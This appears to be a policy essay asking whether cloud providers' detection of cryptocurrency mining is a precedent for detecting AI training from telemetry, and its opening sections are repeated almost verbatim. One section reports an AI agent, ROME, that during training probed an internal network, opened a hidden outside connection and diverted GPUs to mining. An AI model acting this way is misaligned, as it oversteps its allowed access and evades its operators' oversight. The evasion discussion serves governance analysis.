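# Cloud detection of cryptocurrency mining as a precedent for classifying AI training

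## Mining, cloud computing and the argument from precedent

Cryptocurrency mining is a computation that people run to earn digital coins. Cloud providers, the companies that rent out computers over the internet, have for years searched their machines for unauthorized mining by intruders and customers. People also train large AI models on rented machines, and governments have begun to regulate this training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and it puts extra duties on the developer. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK depend on developers' self-reported figures and have no independent technical way to check them.

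If cloud providers can recognize cryptocurrency mining from the outside, perhaps they can also tell AI training apart from other work. The strength of this argument depends on some particulars of mining and of the cloud business.

### What mining computes

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin records payments in a shared ledger that no single company controls. Under proof of work, a kind of lottery determines who adds the next batch of payments, called a block. A miner takes the contents of the proposed block, attaches an arbitrary number, and runs both through a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any input into a number of set length. Nobody can predict the result without running the procedure. If the result is below a target, the miner adds the block and collects new coins. If not, the miner changes the attached number and hashes again.

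No known method of finding a winning number beats trial and error. With a hash 256 bits long and a target T, each attempt succeeds with probability about T/2^256, so a miner needs roughly 2^256/T attempts on average. The currency's software lowers T when more machines join, which keeps blocks arriving at a steady pace. Checking a winning number takes only a single hash. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how countries could check on each other's AI projects, mentions mining because an outsider can confirm the output quickly and with near-certainty, without redoing the work.

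A single machine might mine for years and win nothing, so most miners join a mining pool, a server that hands out work to many machines and shares the reward among them. Each machine sends the pool its near misses, which are results that meet an easier target. The pool pays in proportion to these because they are a fair measure of how much hashing the machine has done. Miners get a small regular income instead of a rare large prize, but they have to stay in contact with the pool's server to receive it. Pools are also useful to people who steal computing power. In an account of attacks on its cloud customers, with figures from 2023, Microsoft describes intruders who combined the processing power of several victims' machines by connecting them to a pool.

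### Who gets the bill

Mining is profitable only when the coins are worth more than the hardware and electricity used to mine them. Competition keeps margins thin, because any profit attracts more machines, which makes coins harder to mine. The miners who survive tend to have cheap power and, for currencies like Bitcoin, chips built only for hashing. A cloud customer is much worse off, because they rent a general-purpose machine at a price that also covers the provider's buildings, staff and profit.

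Microsoft concludes that mining on cloud machines is not financially viable for anyone who pays for them. This holds even for graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work, which mine far faster than ordinary processors. In early 2023, the best GPU for mining was Nvidia's A100, which made about 175 million attempts a second when mining an offshoot of the currency Ethereum, seven times the rate of the cheaper T4. Intruders sought out both chips. Some attacks ran up more than $300,000 in fees, which Microsoft cites to illustrate how unprofitable cloud mining is for paying customers.

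Unauthorized mining in the cloud is mostly a way to make someone else pay for the computing. The victim and the pressure to find the miner differ a good deal from case to case, though writers often treat it as one problem.

Cryptojacking is mining cryptocurrency on computers taken over without their owner's or renter's consent. In the cloud, an intruder typically obtains a customer's login and starts new machines on the customer's account. The customer gets the bill and may run short of capacity for its own business, while the provider faces a disputed invoice and an angry client. Both therefore want the miner found immediately, and nobody with a right to the account has reason to object to the search. But the intruder acts under a legitimate user's name, which Microsoft believes makes cryptojacking harder for a provider to detect than the abuse of free trials.

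In free-trial or payment fraud, the miner opens the account personally and uses up promotional credit or pays with a stolen card. The loss falls on the provider, or on the cardholder and the bank. The provider has its own money at stake, so it has reason to investigate without waiting for a customer to complain.

Some customers pay in full but mine in breach of the provider's terms. Like trial and payment fraud, this is prohibited customer mining, but the provider has been paid and no victim will be billed for it. Any harm comes from machines running at full load day and night on capacity that the provider may have planned to share. This kind of mining should also be uncommon, for the reason Microsoft gives. It makes sense chiefly for customers who have already paid for machines that would otherwise sit idle, or who do not mind losing money.

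A developer who trains a large model on rented machines resembles a customer who mines at their own expense. Both use their own accounts and pay for the machines, without theft or fraud. If mining at one's own expense is rarely profitable, providers must have learned most of what they know about catching miners from cases of theft and fraud, where some of the evidence is of the theft rather than the mining. Microsoft's warning signs, for example, include a user who has never started a machine before and suddenly orders GPUs. An AI company operating normally may not show any such sign.

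### What a provider can see

Providers usually rent out virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, although several may share one physical server. The provider runs these machines with software called a hypervisor, which sits beneath them and might give the provider access to two different kinds of information, content and telemetry. Content is the customer's code, data and memory. Telemetry is measurements of a machine's operation, such as power draw, utilization and network volume. Some telemetry can come from hardware performance counters, which are processor registers that count events such as instructions executed or cache misses.

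Customers can limit what the provider sees. Some rent a whole server as "bare metal", which runs without the provider's hypervisor, though Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud* that the provider still controls the network. Others use confidential computing, hardware encryption that keeps a running workload's memory unreadable to the provider. In both cases, the provider can still observe the machine's power use and network traffic.

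Workload classification means deciding what kind of computation a customer is running, such as mining, AI training or inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, while inference runs a finished model to produce outputs. Both can occupy large numbers of the same chips, so a useful classifier has to distinguish them from each other as well as from mining, graphics and scientific simulation. Heim and colleagues distinguish classification from what they call compute accounting, which estimates how much computation a customer has used for any purpose. Regulators who care only about very large training runs need both. A provider that forbids mining does not need compute accounting, because any amount of mining breaks its rule.

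Four measures describe how well a detector works. Suppose it monitors 1,000 machines, 10 of which are mining, and flags 9 of those 10 and 20 of the other 990.

- The base rate, how common the real cases are in the population being screened, is 1%.
- Recall, the share of real cases that the detector flags, is 90%.
- The false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases that it flags, is about 2%.
- Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, is only 31%, because 20 of the 29 flags fall on innocent machines.

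### The argument in six premises

Few writers spell out the step from mining to AI training. Reconstructed, the argument goes like this:

1. Providers detect mining without reading content.
2. They can do so because mining leaves a distinctive trace.
3. Errors are rare enough for providers to act on what they find.
4. Evasion costs miners enough that detection holds up.
5. AI training is comparable on all these points.
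6. Providers have comparable authority and motive to look for it.

Therefore providers can classify AI training in the same way.

Premises 1 to 4 concern only mining, and they could be true even if nothing follows about AI. The argument depends on premise 1 more than it seems to. If providers in practice catch miners by scanning memory or recognizing the address of a known pool, their success is little evidence of what telemetry can do without those methods. Premise 2 doesn't specify what the trace must be distinguishable from. Miners have to stand out from ordinary customers, but a training run also has to stand out from inference on the same chips.

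The acceptable error rate depends on the consequences of a mistake. A provider loses little if it wrongly suspends a free trial, but it may lose a customer if it wrongly reports a paying developer to a government. Heim and colleagues think that even a 5% error rate could be too high for such reports.

Premise 4 is where I would expect a sceptic to press hardest, were it not that the comparison cuts both ways.

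## Mining, cloud computing and the argument from precedent

Cryptocurrency mining is a computation that people run to earn digital coins. Cloud providers, which rent out computers over the internet, have for years searched their machines for unauthorized mining by intruders and customers. People also train large AI models on rented machines, and governments have begun to regulate that training. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, and it puts extra duties on the developer. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that regulators in the EU, the US and the UK depend on figures that developers report themselves and have no independent technical way to check them.

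If cloud providers can recognize cryptocurrency mining from the outside, perhaps they can also tell AI training apart from other work. The strength of this argument depends on some details of mining and of the cloud business.

### What mining computes

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin records payments in a shared ledger that no single company controls. A kind of lottery called proof of work determines who adds the next batch of payments, or block. A miner takes the contents of the proposed block, attaches an arbitrary number, and runs both through a hash function, a fixed procedure that turns any input into a number of set length. Nobody can predict the result without running the procedure. If the result falls below a target, the miner adds the block and collects new coins. If not, the miner changes the arbitrary number and hashes again.

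No known method finds a winning number faster than trial and error. With a 256-bit hash and a target T, each attempt succeeds with a probability of about T/2^256, so a miner needs about 2^256/T attempts on average. The currency's software lowers T when more machines join, which keeps blocks arriving at a steady pace. Checking a winning number takes only one hash. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how countries could check on each other's AI projects, mentions mining because an outsider can confirm the output quickly and with near-certainty, without redoing the work.

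A single machine might run for years without earning a reward, so most miners join a mining pool, a server that hands out mining work to many machines and shares the reward among them. Each machine sends the pool its near misses, which are results that beat an easier target. The pool pays in proportion to these because they are a fair measure of how much hashing the machine has done. Miners get small, regular payments instead of rare, large ones, but must stay in contact with the pool's server. Intruders have also used pools to combine processing power stolen from several victims, according to a Microsoft account of attacks on its cloud customers that includes figures from 2023.

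### Who gets the bill

Mining is profitable only when the coins are worth more than the hardware and electricity used to produce them. Any profit attracts more machines, which makes mining more difficult and keeps margins thin. Miners who stay in business tend to have cheap power and, for currencies like Bitcoin, chips built only for hashing. Cloud customers are at a much greater disadvantage because they rent general-purpose machines at prices that also cover the provider's buildings, staff and profit.

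Microsoft concludes that mining on cloud machines is not financially viable for anyone who pays for them. This includes machines with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work and mine far faster than ordinary processors. In early 2023 the best of these chips for mining, Nvidia's A100, made about 175 million attempts a second when mining an offshoot of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, seven times the rate of the older T4. Intruders sought out both chips. Some of the attacks ran up more than $300,000 in fees, which Microsoft cites to illustrate how unprofitable cloud mining is for paying customers.

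Unauthorized mining in the cloud is mostly a way to make someone else pay for the computing. The victim and the pressure to find the miner vary considerably from case to case.

Cryptojacking is mining on computers taken over without their owner's or renter's consent. In the cloud, an intruder typically obtains a customer's login and starts new machines on the customer's account. The customer receives the bill and may run short of capacity for its own business. Both the customer and the provider want the miner found at once, because the provider otherwise faces a disputed invoice and an angry client. Nobody with a right to the account has reason to object to the search. However, the intruder acts under a legitimate user's name, which in Microsoft's view makes cryptojacking harder to detect than the abuse of free trials.

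In free-trial or payment fraud, the miner opens the account personally and uses up promotional credit or pays with a stolen card. The loss falls on the provider, or on the cardholder and the bank. The provider is protecting its own money, so it has reason to investigate without waiting for a customer to complain.

A customer may also pay in full but mine in breach of the provider's terms. Like trial and payment fraud, this is prohibited customer mining, but the provider is paid and no victim is billed. Any harm comes from machines running at full load around the clock on capacity that the provider may have planned to share. Given the economics, this should also be uncommon, since it makes sense mainly for someone who has already paid for machines that would otherwise sit idle, or who does not mind losing money.

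A developer who trains a large model on rented machines resembles a miner who pays for computing, since both use their own accounts and steal nothing. If mining at one's own expense is rarely profitable, most of what providers have learned about catching miners must come from cases of intrusion and fraud, where some of the evidence points to the crime rather than to the mining. For example, Microsoft's warning signs include a user who has never started a machine before and suddenly orders GPUs, which a legitimate AI company need not do.

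### What a provider can see

Providers usually rent out virtual machines, each of which behaves like a separate computer with its own operating system, although several may share one physical server. The provider runs them with software called a hypervisor, which sits beneath the virtual machines. From there, the provider might obtain both content and telemetry. Content is the customer's code, data and memory. Telemetry is measurements of how a machine is running, such as power draw, utilization and network volume. Some telemetry can come from hardware performance counters, which are registers in a processor that count events such as instructions executed or cache misses.

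Customers can limit what a cloud provider sees of their workloads. Some rent a whole "bare metal" server, which runs without the provider's hypervisor, though the provider still controls the network, as Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024) note in *Governing Through the Cloud*. Others use confidential computing, hardware encryption that keeps a running workload's memory unreadable to the provider. In both cases, the provider can still observe the machine's power draw and network traffic.

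Workload classification means deciding what kind of computation a customer is running, such as mining, AI training or inference. Training adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that hold what it has learned, while inference runs a finished model to produce outputs. Both can occupy large numbers of the same chips, so a useful classifier has to separate them from each other as well as from mining, graphics and scientific simulation. Heim and colleagues distinguish classification from what they call compute accounting, which estimates how much computation a customer has used, whatever its purpose. Regulators who care only about very large training runs need both. A provider that bans all mining needs only classification, because any amount of mining breaks the rule.

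Four measures describe how well a detector works. Suppose it monitors 1,000 machines, 10 of which are mining, and flags 9 of those 10 and 20 of the other 990.

- The base rate, how common the real cases are in the population under scrutiny, is 1%.
- Recall, the share of real cases that the detector flags, is 90%.
- The false-positive rate, the share of innocent cases that it flags, is about 2%.
- Precision, the share of flagged cases that are real, is only 31%, because 20 of the 29 flags fall on innocent machines.

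### The argument in six premises

Few writers spell out the step from mining to AI training. Reconstructed, the argument goes like this:

1. Providers detect mining without reading content.
2. They can do so because mining leaves a distinctive trace.
3. Errors are rare enough for providers to act on what they find.
4. Evasion costs miners enough that detection holds up.
5. AI training is comparable on all these points.
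6. Providers have comparable authority and motive to look for it.

Therefore providers can classify AI training in the same way.

Premises 1 to 4 concern only mining, and they could be true without implying anything about AI. The words "without reading content" are important because if providers in practice catch miners by scanning memory or recognizing the address of a known pool, their success is little evidence of what telemetry can do without such help. Premise 2 does not specify what the trace is distinctive from. Detecting mining requires telling it apart from ordinary customers' workloads, but detecting training also requires telling it apart from inference on the same chips.

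The acceptable error rate depends on how much harm a mistake does. A provider loses little by wrongly suspending a free trial, but it may lose a paying developer as a customer if it wrongly reports them to a government. Heim and colleagues think that even a 5% error rate could be too high for such reports.

Comparing AI developers with cryptojackers gives reasons to expect both less and more evasion. A cryptojacker who slows the mining down to hide it earns less but still profits, because they don't pay for the machines. A developer pays for every wasted hour, and Heim and colleagues suggest that on a training run costing tens of millions of dollars, the waste might be a real deterrent. But hiding a miner is worth no more than the coins it produces, while a developer may value a finished model at many times its training cost. Heim and colleagues expect the incentive to evade detection to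 grow as models become more lucrative.

Premise 5 combines several claims, and some could be true while others are false. For example, training might leave as clear a trace as mining but be easier to disguise. Premise 6 is not about engineering. Its plausibility comes from cases of cryptojacking and fraud, where the provider or its customer is losing money, and it is weakest for paying customers, whom AI developers most resemble.

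### Who draws the comparison

Explicit appeals to mining as a precedent are rare. The clearest comes from Rahman and Tajdari (2026), who built a classifier to identify AI training from nine routine GPU readings and then tried to fool it, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. In 2019, Gangwal and colleagues used hardware performance counters to detect covert mining, which Rahman and Tajdari call "a conceptually very similar problem". Gangwal and colleagues also predicted that miners could obscure the signature by limiting their mining, though this would reduce profit, and Rahman and Tajdari see the same trade-off for a developer who slows a training run to disguise it. This supports parts of premises 2, 4 and 5. But the comparison takes up only a few sentences in a review of related work, and it concerns an academic classifier rather than cloud providers' record in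 practice.

In their experiments, they also used mining as a workload for the detector to rule out. They included 36 mining runs among the non-AI workloads, and in some evasion attempts they made training imitate mining.

Heim and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, but argue mainly from the telemetry that providers already hold. Providers record hardware, hours, power and traffic for billing and maintenance, and to catch fraud and abuse. Heim and colleagues reason that large training runs should produce recognizable patterns in these records, so providers can probably classify them. To support the idea that private companies should check on their customers, they cite airlines, banks and the rules on child sexual abuse material. Ansari follows much the same reasoning, and wrote in April 2026 that nobody had yet systematically tested such classifiers against deliberately disguised workloads.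 Rahman and Tajdari published their tests the same year.

Other writers on AI governance use other precedents. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, starts from the inspection of nuclear facilities, where the same centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or bombs. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, start from banks' identity checks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) bases its optimism about classification on earlier experiments in classifying workloads, while *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists reliable classification from providers' existing data as an unsolved problem. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) treats mining as an obstacle to identifying AI data centers. The US has 137 known mining sites, some drawing as much as 500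 megawatts, so an inspector cannot identify an AI data center by the size of its electricity load.

Cloud companies had an obvious occasion to mention mining in January 2024, when the US Department of Commerce (2024) proposed that they report foreign customers who train large AI models with potential uses in cyberattacks. President Trump rescinded the order behind the AI part of the proposal a year later (Kelly and Saade, 2025). In response to the proposal, BSA (2024), a trade group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, wrote that providers lack the "technical ability" to distinguish among the purposes of large-scale computing. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), which speaks mostly for small and medium-sized firms, went further, saying that providers "do not have the means to monitor customer workloads" and cannot know when a customer is training any AI model. Yet the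 coalition also wrote that providers have extensive experience in detecting fraud and abuse, and CCIA (2024), another trade group, wrote that leading providers already use "blackbox monitoring" for that purpose. Neither BSA nor CCIA mentions mining.

Both claims were self-interested. The groups opposed the reporting duty, so they had a reason to play down what providers can see. The proposal also offered companies with good anti-abuse programs relief from its identity checks, which was a reason to emphasize what providers catch. The claims are also less contradictory than they look, because the rule depended on a model's potential for cyberattacks, which measurements of power or traffic would not reveal. The coalition's unqualified statement about training is harder to accept. In interviews that Heim and colleagues held between October 2023 and February 2024, six commercial providers, large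 and small, indicated that companies like theirs often already collect this kind of telemetry and use it to understand what their customers are running.

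## What providers look at when they detect mining

Premise 1 holds that providers detect mining without reading content. Google, Amazon and Microsoft publish documentation for the mining detectors they sell, so outsiders can check a good part of this claim. The evidence falls into a rough order, according to how far it reaches into the customer's work:

1. bills, quotas and account activity
2. network records, such as which addresses a machine contacts
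3. power draw, utilization and hardware performance counters
4. scans of the virtual machine's memory
5. security software running inside the machine

Almost all of the public documentation describes products for customers, who typically turn them on and receive the alerts. This works against cryptojacking, because the customer wants to know about it. It does little against prohibited customer mining, because the miner controls the account and would receive the alerts. To catch those customers, a provider needs its own abuse detection, and providers publish far less about that.

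### Bills and account activity

A high bill is the crudest evidence of mining, and it comes late. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, says its customers often discover miners only after noticing the cost or running short of computing power.

Account activity gives an earlier warning. Starting a machine requires a request to the provider's control system, which logs who made the request, from what address and when. AWS sells a threat-detection service, GuardDuty, that reads a copy of this log. According to AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources*, the service keeps a profile of each user's habits in every region where the customer has turned it on. AWS recommends turning it on everywhere because intruders may try to create machines in regions the customer hardly uses. Microsoft's *Alerts for Resource Manager* describes similar alerts for the system through which customers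 of its Azure cloud create and manage their machines.

Providers also cap the number of machines an account may run. When a customer asks to raise this cap, the provider learns that the customer suddenly wants much more computing.

Providers can detect these signals without reading customers' content, but the signals only show that somebody is using an account in an unusual way, not that they are mining. An intruder who used a stolen login to train an AI model could trigger the same alerts, while the account's rightful owner could mine for months without triggering them.

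### Network records

When a miner contacts its pool, it leaves records outside the machine. GuardDuty uses two kinds of these records, flow logs and DNS logs. Flow logs list a machine's connections, including the addresses at both ends and the amount of traffic, but not the content. DNS logs record the requests a program makes to a directory service, called a DNS resolver, to look up a server's numerical address from its name.

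GuardDuty checks both kinds of record for addresses associated with cryptocurrency. AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types* describes three such alerts for ordinary virtual machines:

- The machine contacted a numerical address associated with cryptocurrency.
- The machine looked up a domain name associated with cryptocurrency.
- The machine looked up a cryptocurrency-related name with a poor reputation, according to a model that scores domains.

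The customer only has to turn GuardDuty on. AWS then feeds it a separate copy of the logs, even if the customer has never set up logging. GuardDuty extracts the fields it uses and discards the copy. It sends its alerts to the customer.

These alerts are evidence of contact with a cryptocurrency service, which is weaker than evidence of mining. A machine that manages someone's coins or takes part in other blockchain activity can also trigger them. For these cases, AWS advises the customer to write a suppression rule, which silences a particular alert for a particular machine. The customer therefore decides whether the traffic is a problem. That makes sense for a security product, but it would be an odd way to enforce a ban that applies to the customer.

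Coverage is also incomplete. AWS can read DNS lookups only from machines that use its own resolver, which is the default, but customers can choose another. GuardDuty partly makes up for the missing lookups with an alert for machines that begin using an unfamiliar public resolver. This alert is based on a change in the machine's behavior, so it doesn't require a list of suspicious addresses. Alerts that rely on flow logs do not cover IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses.

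A DNS lookup is more like the address on an envelope than the letter inside. One could still call it content, since it discloses which service the customer's program is looking up, but the program sends that name to the provider's resolver, which has to read it to answer. Network records are the best support for premise 1 because they let a provider notice probable mining without looking at the customer's code, data or memory.

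### Power, utilization and performance counters

Mining keeps processors busy around the clock, so monitoring utilization can help detect it. AWS treats sustained high processor or GPU use as one sign of mining when it does not fit the customer's normal business. It suggests that customers use its monitoring service, CloudWatch, to set alarms for unusual spikes.

The customer has to set these alarms because the customer knows what the machines are supposed to be doing. A GPU running at full load at 3 a.m. would be alarming at an accounting firm but normal at an AI company. AWS could see the same reading and be unable to tell whether it was a problem.

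Hardware performance counters give more information about the kind of computation, because hashing uses a different mix of instructions from most other work. Google's detector uses processor counters as one input. Microsoft has added Intel's Threat Detection Technology, which draws on such counters, to improve cryptojacking protection in Defender for Endpoint, its security software for individual computers.

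Neither product shows that a provider can detect mining from counters alone. Defender for Endpoint runs on the computer it protects, so it does not monitor it from outside. All three types of mining alert that Google lists for its detector depend on finding something in the customer's memory. Neither Google's detector nor GuardDuty uses power draw as an input.

Heim and colleagues expect providers to use telemetry to recognize AI training, but telemetry is also the signal with the least evidence of commercial use in detecting mining. This is a problem for the argument from precedent. Academics have built mining classifiers from counters alone, but their experiments are a different kind of evidence from years of use by a cloud provider.

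### Scans of guest memory

Google has documented its mining detector, VM Threat Detection, in more detail than most providers have documented theirs. It is part of the Security Command Center security package and works from the hypervisor, which can read virtual machines' memory while they run.

Google product manager Peacock explained this design at the service's launch in *Protecting customers against cryptomining threats with VM Threat Detection*. Security software inside a machine slows it down, needs maintenance and gives intruders something to attack. A scan from the hypervisor avoids these problems and is hard to tamper with. Google started with mining because most intruders were doing it. Peacock cites a Google report in which 86% of the compromised cloud machines had been used for mining.

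Google Cloud scans each virtual machine for known mining software immediately after the machine is created and every 30 minutes from then on.

**Hash matching.** Computers divide memory into small blocks called pages. If two machines load the same program, some of their pages will hold identical bytes. VM Threat Detection uses a hash function to reduce each page to a short fingerprint. It then compares these fingerprints with those of known mining programs. Renaming the program's file doesn't affect the match, but any change to a page changes its fingerprint, so this method works best on software Google has already seen.

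**Pattern rules.** Security analysts use the YARA language to describe patterns for a scanner to look for. Google's example of a useful pattern is a proof-of-work constant. Hash functions mix their input with certain fixed numbers that any program computing the function needs, so these numbers can reveal a miner even when the rest of its code is unfamiliar. But some constants would be poor evidence by themselves. Bitcoin's hash function, SHA-256, also helps secure ordinary websites, so a good rule has to look for something more specific to mining.

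When it finds a match, VM Threat Detection tries to identify the running program responsible. Google Cloud's *Use Virtual Machine Threat Detection* includes a sample alert in which the fingerprints match version 6.12.2 of XMRig, a popular mining program, and four pattern rules also match. The alert gives the program's name, its location on the disk and the command-line arguments used to start it. If the mining continues, the customer gets a new alert each day.

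This scan reads the contents of customers' memory. Google Cloud says that automated systems process the data and that the service analyzes only what is necessary to detect threats. These safeguards limit what Google learns about its customers, but the scan still depends on reading content. Even some inputs that sound like telemetry probably require this access. For example, the detector uses a list of application names and the processor use of each program. A hypervisor can measure the activity of virtual processors but not of individual programs, so it presumably has to get this information from the operating system's records in the customer's memory.

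During the public preview, customers had to opt in to the scans. Google now turns the scans on automatically for organizations with the Premium version of Security Command Center, but these customers can turn them off entirely or for particular projects. The alerts appear in the customer's security console.

Confidential computing sets a firmer limit, because VM Threat Detection cannot scan the encrypted memory of Google's Confidential VMs. Peacock also presents this as a commitment to customers, writing that the service never processes memory from confidential machines. The detector also misses miners on machines with Arm-based processors and many that run on Windows. Google might close those gaps with more engineering, but letting the provider scan a Confidential VM would defeat the VM's purpose.

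The list of inputs also lacks measurements from GPUs, though it includes the virtual machine's memory and counters from its main processor. This gap matters for AI because most of the computation and memory use in training takes place on GPUs.

### Security software inside the machine

The most intrusive option is a security agent, a program that runs inside the customer's machine and reports what happens there. AWS offers one through Runtime Monitoring, an optional part of GuardDuty. Customers can install the agent themselves or let GuardDuty install it, according to AWS's *How it works*.

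The agent monitors the operating system, network connections and access to files. It also collects the arguments of the commands that people and programs run. AWS gives the example of a Linux tool that starts and stops background services. The agent records both that someone used the tool and which service they stopped. This could reveal an intruder turning off the security software. The agent sends its records to AWS for analysis. Customers can read the resulting alerts but not the records, according to AWS's *Collected runtime event types that GuardDuty uses*.

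The agent adds detail about mining that network records lack. A flow log can show that a machine contacted a mining pool, but the equivalent alert in AWS's *GuardDuty Runtime Monitoring finding types* also identifies the program that made the connection and the chain of programs that launched it. Another alert indicates that mining software has run on the machine, whether or not it has contacted a suspicious address. But AWS warns that a malicious actor may control some of what the agent records, such as file paths.

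Microsoft's closest equivalent is Defender for Cloud, a security service with several paid plans. The alerts customers get depend on which plans they have turned on and how they have configured them, according to Microsoft's *Security alerts*. Microsoft's *Alerts for Windows machines* explains that Defender for Servers Plan 2 provides alerts about individual machines in addition to those from Defender for Endpoint. Alerts that require analyzing network traffic, which is the less intrusive kind of evidence, may take longer to arrive than alerts about suspicious programs.

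Microsoft has had at least four alerts for mining on individual machines. Their names refer to a possible download of mining software, a miner that may have started, a running program associated with mining, and behavior related to mining. These names suggest that most of the evidence came from inside the machine. Microsoft now lists all four alerts as deprecated, but it may still be looking for miners. In its account of attacks on cloud customers, Microsoft says that Defender for Cloud and a related product, Defender for Cloud Apps, can detect mining.

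### How providers check on their own customers

All of these products are designed for customers who cooperate with the provider. A provider enforcing its own ban on mining has to find the miners without their help.

AWS's terms require written approval for mining and bar customers from using promotional credits or free-tier machines for it. Applicants must give their business case, the number of machines, the type of mining, their security measures and an emergency contact. AWS then monitors approved miners to check that they do not attract abuse reports, affect the service's performance or depart from the agreed architecture and security practices.

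A provider could probably do much of this monitoring without reading customers' content. Abuse reports come from other people, performance problems show up in the provider's own systems, and account records show how many machines a customer is running. But AWS does not explain how it monitors customers or how it finds miners who never asked for approval.

Other evidence is just as indirect. CCIA's mention of "blackbox monitoring" and the interviews by Heim and colleagues suggest that providers monitor from the outside, but neither source describes a mining detector. Providers have reason to say little about their methods, since miners could use the details to avoid detection.

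The mining detectors that outsiders can examine are for customers who want protection from intruders. To catch customers who mine at their own expense, providers would have to use internal methods that are not open to outside examination. The argument from precedent is therefore short of evidence about the customers who most closely resemble AI developers, which is where it needs evidence most.

### Where the premise holds

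Premise 1 is true of only some methods. Account and network alerts work without access to the customer's content, but Google's detector needs that access, and confidential computing blocks its scans. Security agents examine more of the customer's work than any outside scan does.

If a provider can find miners from their network traffic, then it seems able to detect mining without reading content, even if it also sells a product that scans memory. This reasoning is harder to apply to AI training, because network alerts are based on who a miner is communicating with, and account alerts are based on suspicious use of an account. A developer training a model on their own account doesn't need a mining pool and may never do anything that looks like theft.

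Among the documented methods, memory scans and security agents come closest to identifying mining itself, and both depend on content. A provider could search memory for common AI software in much the same way, but that would be a precedent for inspecting customers' work. Mining detection would be a precedent for classifying AI training without such inspection only if providers could recognize mining from telemetry alone.

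### An AI agent that mined during its own training

*Let It Flow* (2025), a technical report by a team affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba, describes a case in which someone noticed mining on machines that were training an AI model. The model, ROME, is an AI agent, which means it carries out tasks by using software tools. The team was training it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and the training process adjusts its weights according to how well it does. ROME made its attempts in sandboxes, which are isolated environments meant to keep a program from affecting anything outside.

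Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of security violations from a team's training servers. Some of the traffic was probing the internal network, and some resembled cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected an outside intruder or a misconfigured rule for outgoing traffic, but the violations recurred at irregular times over several training runs.

The team then compared the times of the firewall alerts with its training records. The suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code, and the model's logs showed that ROME had started the actions that led to the traffic. Nobody had asked for these actions, and the tasks did not require them. In one episode, ROME opened a hidden connection from an Alibaba Cloud machine to an outside address. The team also found that ROME had diverted some of its GPUs to mining.

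The report is the main source for these events, but it does not specify which currency ROME mined, for how long or on how many GPUs. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) describes ROME as attempting to mine, which is more cautious than the team's own wording. Axios reports that the team responded by tightening ROME's restrictions and changing its training. Neither the team nor Alibaba immediately answered Axios' questions.

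The case is a hard test for a detector because the GPUs were already in use for training. Billing and quota records would probably have shown nothing, since the team had already obtained the GPUs that ROME used. Utilization would also have been a poor guide, because it is often uneven in this kind of training. The model's attempts at a task vary in length, and *Let It Flow* explains that a few slow ones can leave many GPUs underused while the rest of the system waits. Mining in those gaps would make the machines look busier, which a provider might mistake for more efficient training. Mining at other times would slow the training down, but a provider would not know how fast it should run. The team did know, yet it writes that the first sign of trouble did not come from its training curves.

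A memory scan might have found a known mining program no matter how busy the GPUs were, but scans run 30 minutes apart could have missed a short episode. A security agent would have had the best chance of revealing what was happening, because it could have traced the miner back to the software that ran ROME's commands. GPU performance counters might have shown a change in the kind of computation, if anyone had been collecting them and knew how mining and training differ on those counters.

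Network monitoring detected the mining, and it is arguably the method that best avoids inspecting customer content. But the team could not identify who was responsible from it. Based on the firewall alerts alone, the team thought the activity might come from an intruder, and it needed the model's logs to discover that its own model was responsible. An outside provider without access to the customer's content would have had the alerts but not the logs.

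## Why mining can be recognized from its behavior

The detectors that cloud companies sell mostly find miners by their software or their pool's address. Premise 2 is the broader claim that mining itself leaves a distinctive trace, which researchers have tested by trying to recognize mining from how a machine behaves. A miner repeats one calculation for hours, which produces an unusual pattern of processor activity, and exchanges short messages with a pool, which produces an unusual pattern of network traffic. AI training also involves a lot of repeated calculation but needs no pool, so it matters how much of the researchers' success depends on each pattern.

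### A fixed and public calculation

Most programs mix several kinds of work. A web server, for example, waits for requests, reads files, looks up records and sends replies, in proportions that change through the day. A miner computes hashes continuously, stopping only to fetch new work or report a result. The currency's rules fix the hash function, so anyone who altered it to disguise the calculation would produce results that the rest of the network rejects.

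There are also few such functions to learn. More than 2,000 cryptocurrencies were active in 2019, according to *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues, 2019), but many share a proof-of-work algorithm. The ten largest mining pools, which accounted for 84% of the business early that year, mined sixteen currencies that used only eleven algorithms. Bitcoin and three of its offshoots, for example, use the hash function SHA-256.

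A new currency also cannot keep its algorithm secret. Gangwal and colleagues argue that a currency gains value only once pools support it and outsiders have checked that its algorithm is sound, so the algorithm is public before the currency is worth mining. The developer of a detector can therefore run the algorithm and record its trace in advance. Developers of other security software rarely have this advantage, because most malware writers have no reason to publish their methods.

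The list of mining algorithms changes over time. Ethereum no longer uses proof of work, although several offshoots still do. Monero, which cryptojackers favor because ordinary processors can mine it, has replaced the algorithm it used in 2019. A detector that relied on recordings from 2019 would need new ones, but these changes are public and infrequent enough for a provider to keep up.

Mining algorithms leave different traces because they make different demands on a computer. Bitcoin's mainly uses the processor's arithmetic circuits, while Monero's relies heavily on memory. Each algorithm triggers some processor events more than others, and constant repetition makes the imbalance stand out. A detector therefore needs a separate signature for each algorithm.

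### From counter readings to a verdict

Gangwal and colleagues built a classifier on this principle. Their experiment is now history, but the method is simple enough to follow from start to finish:

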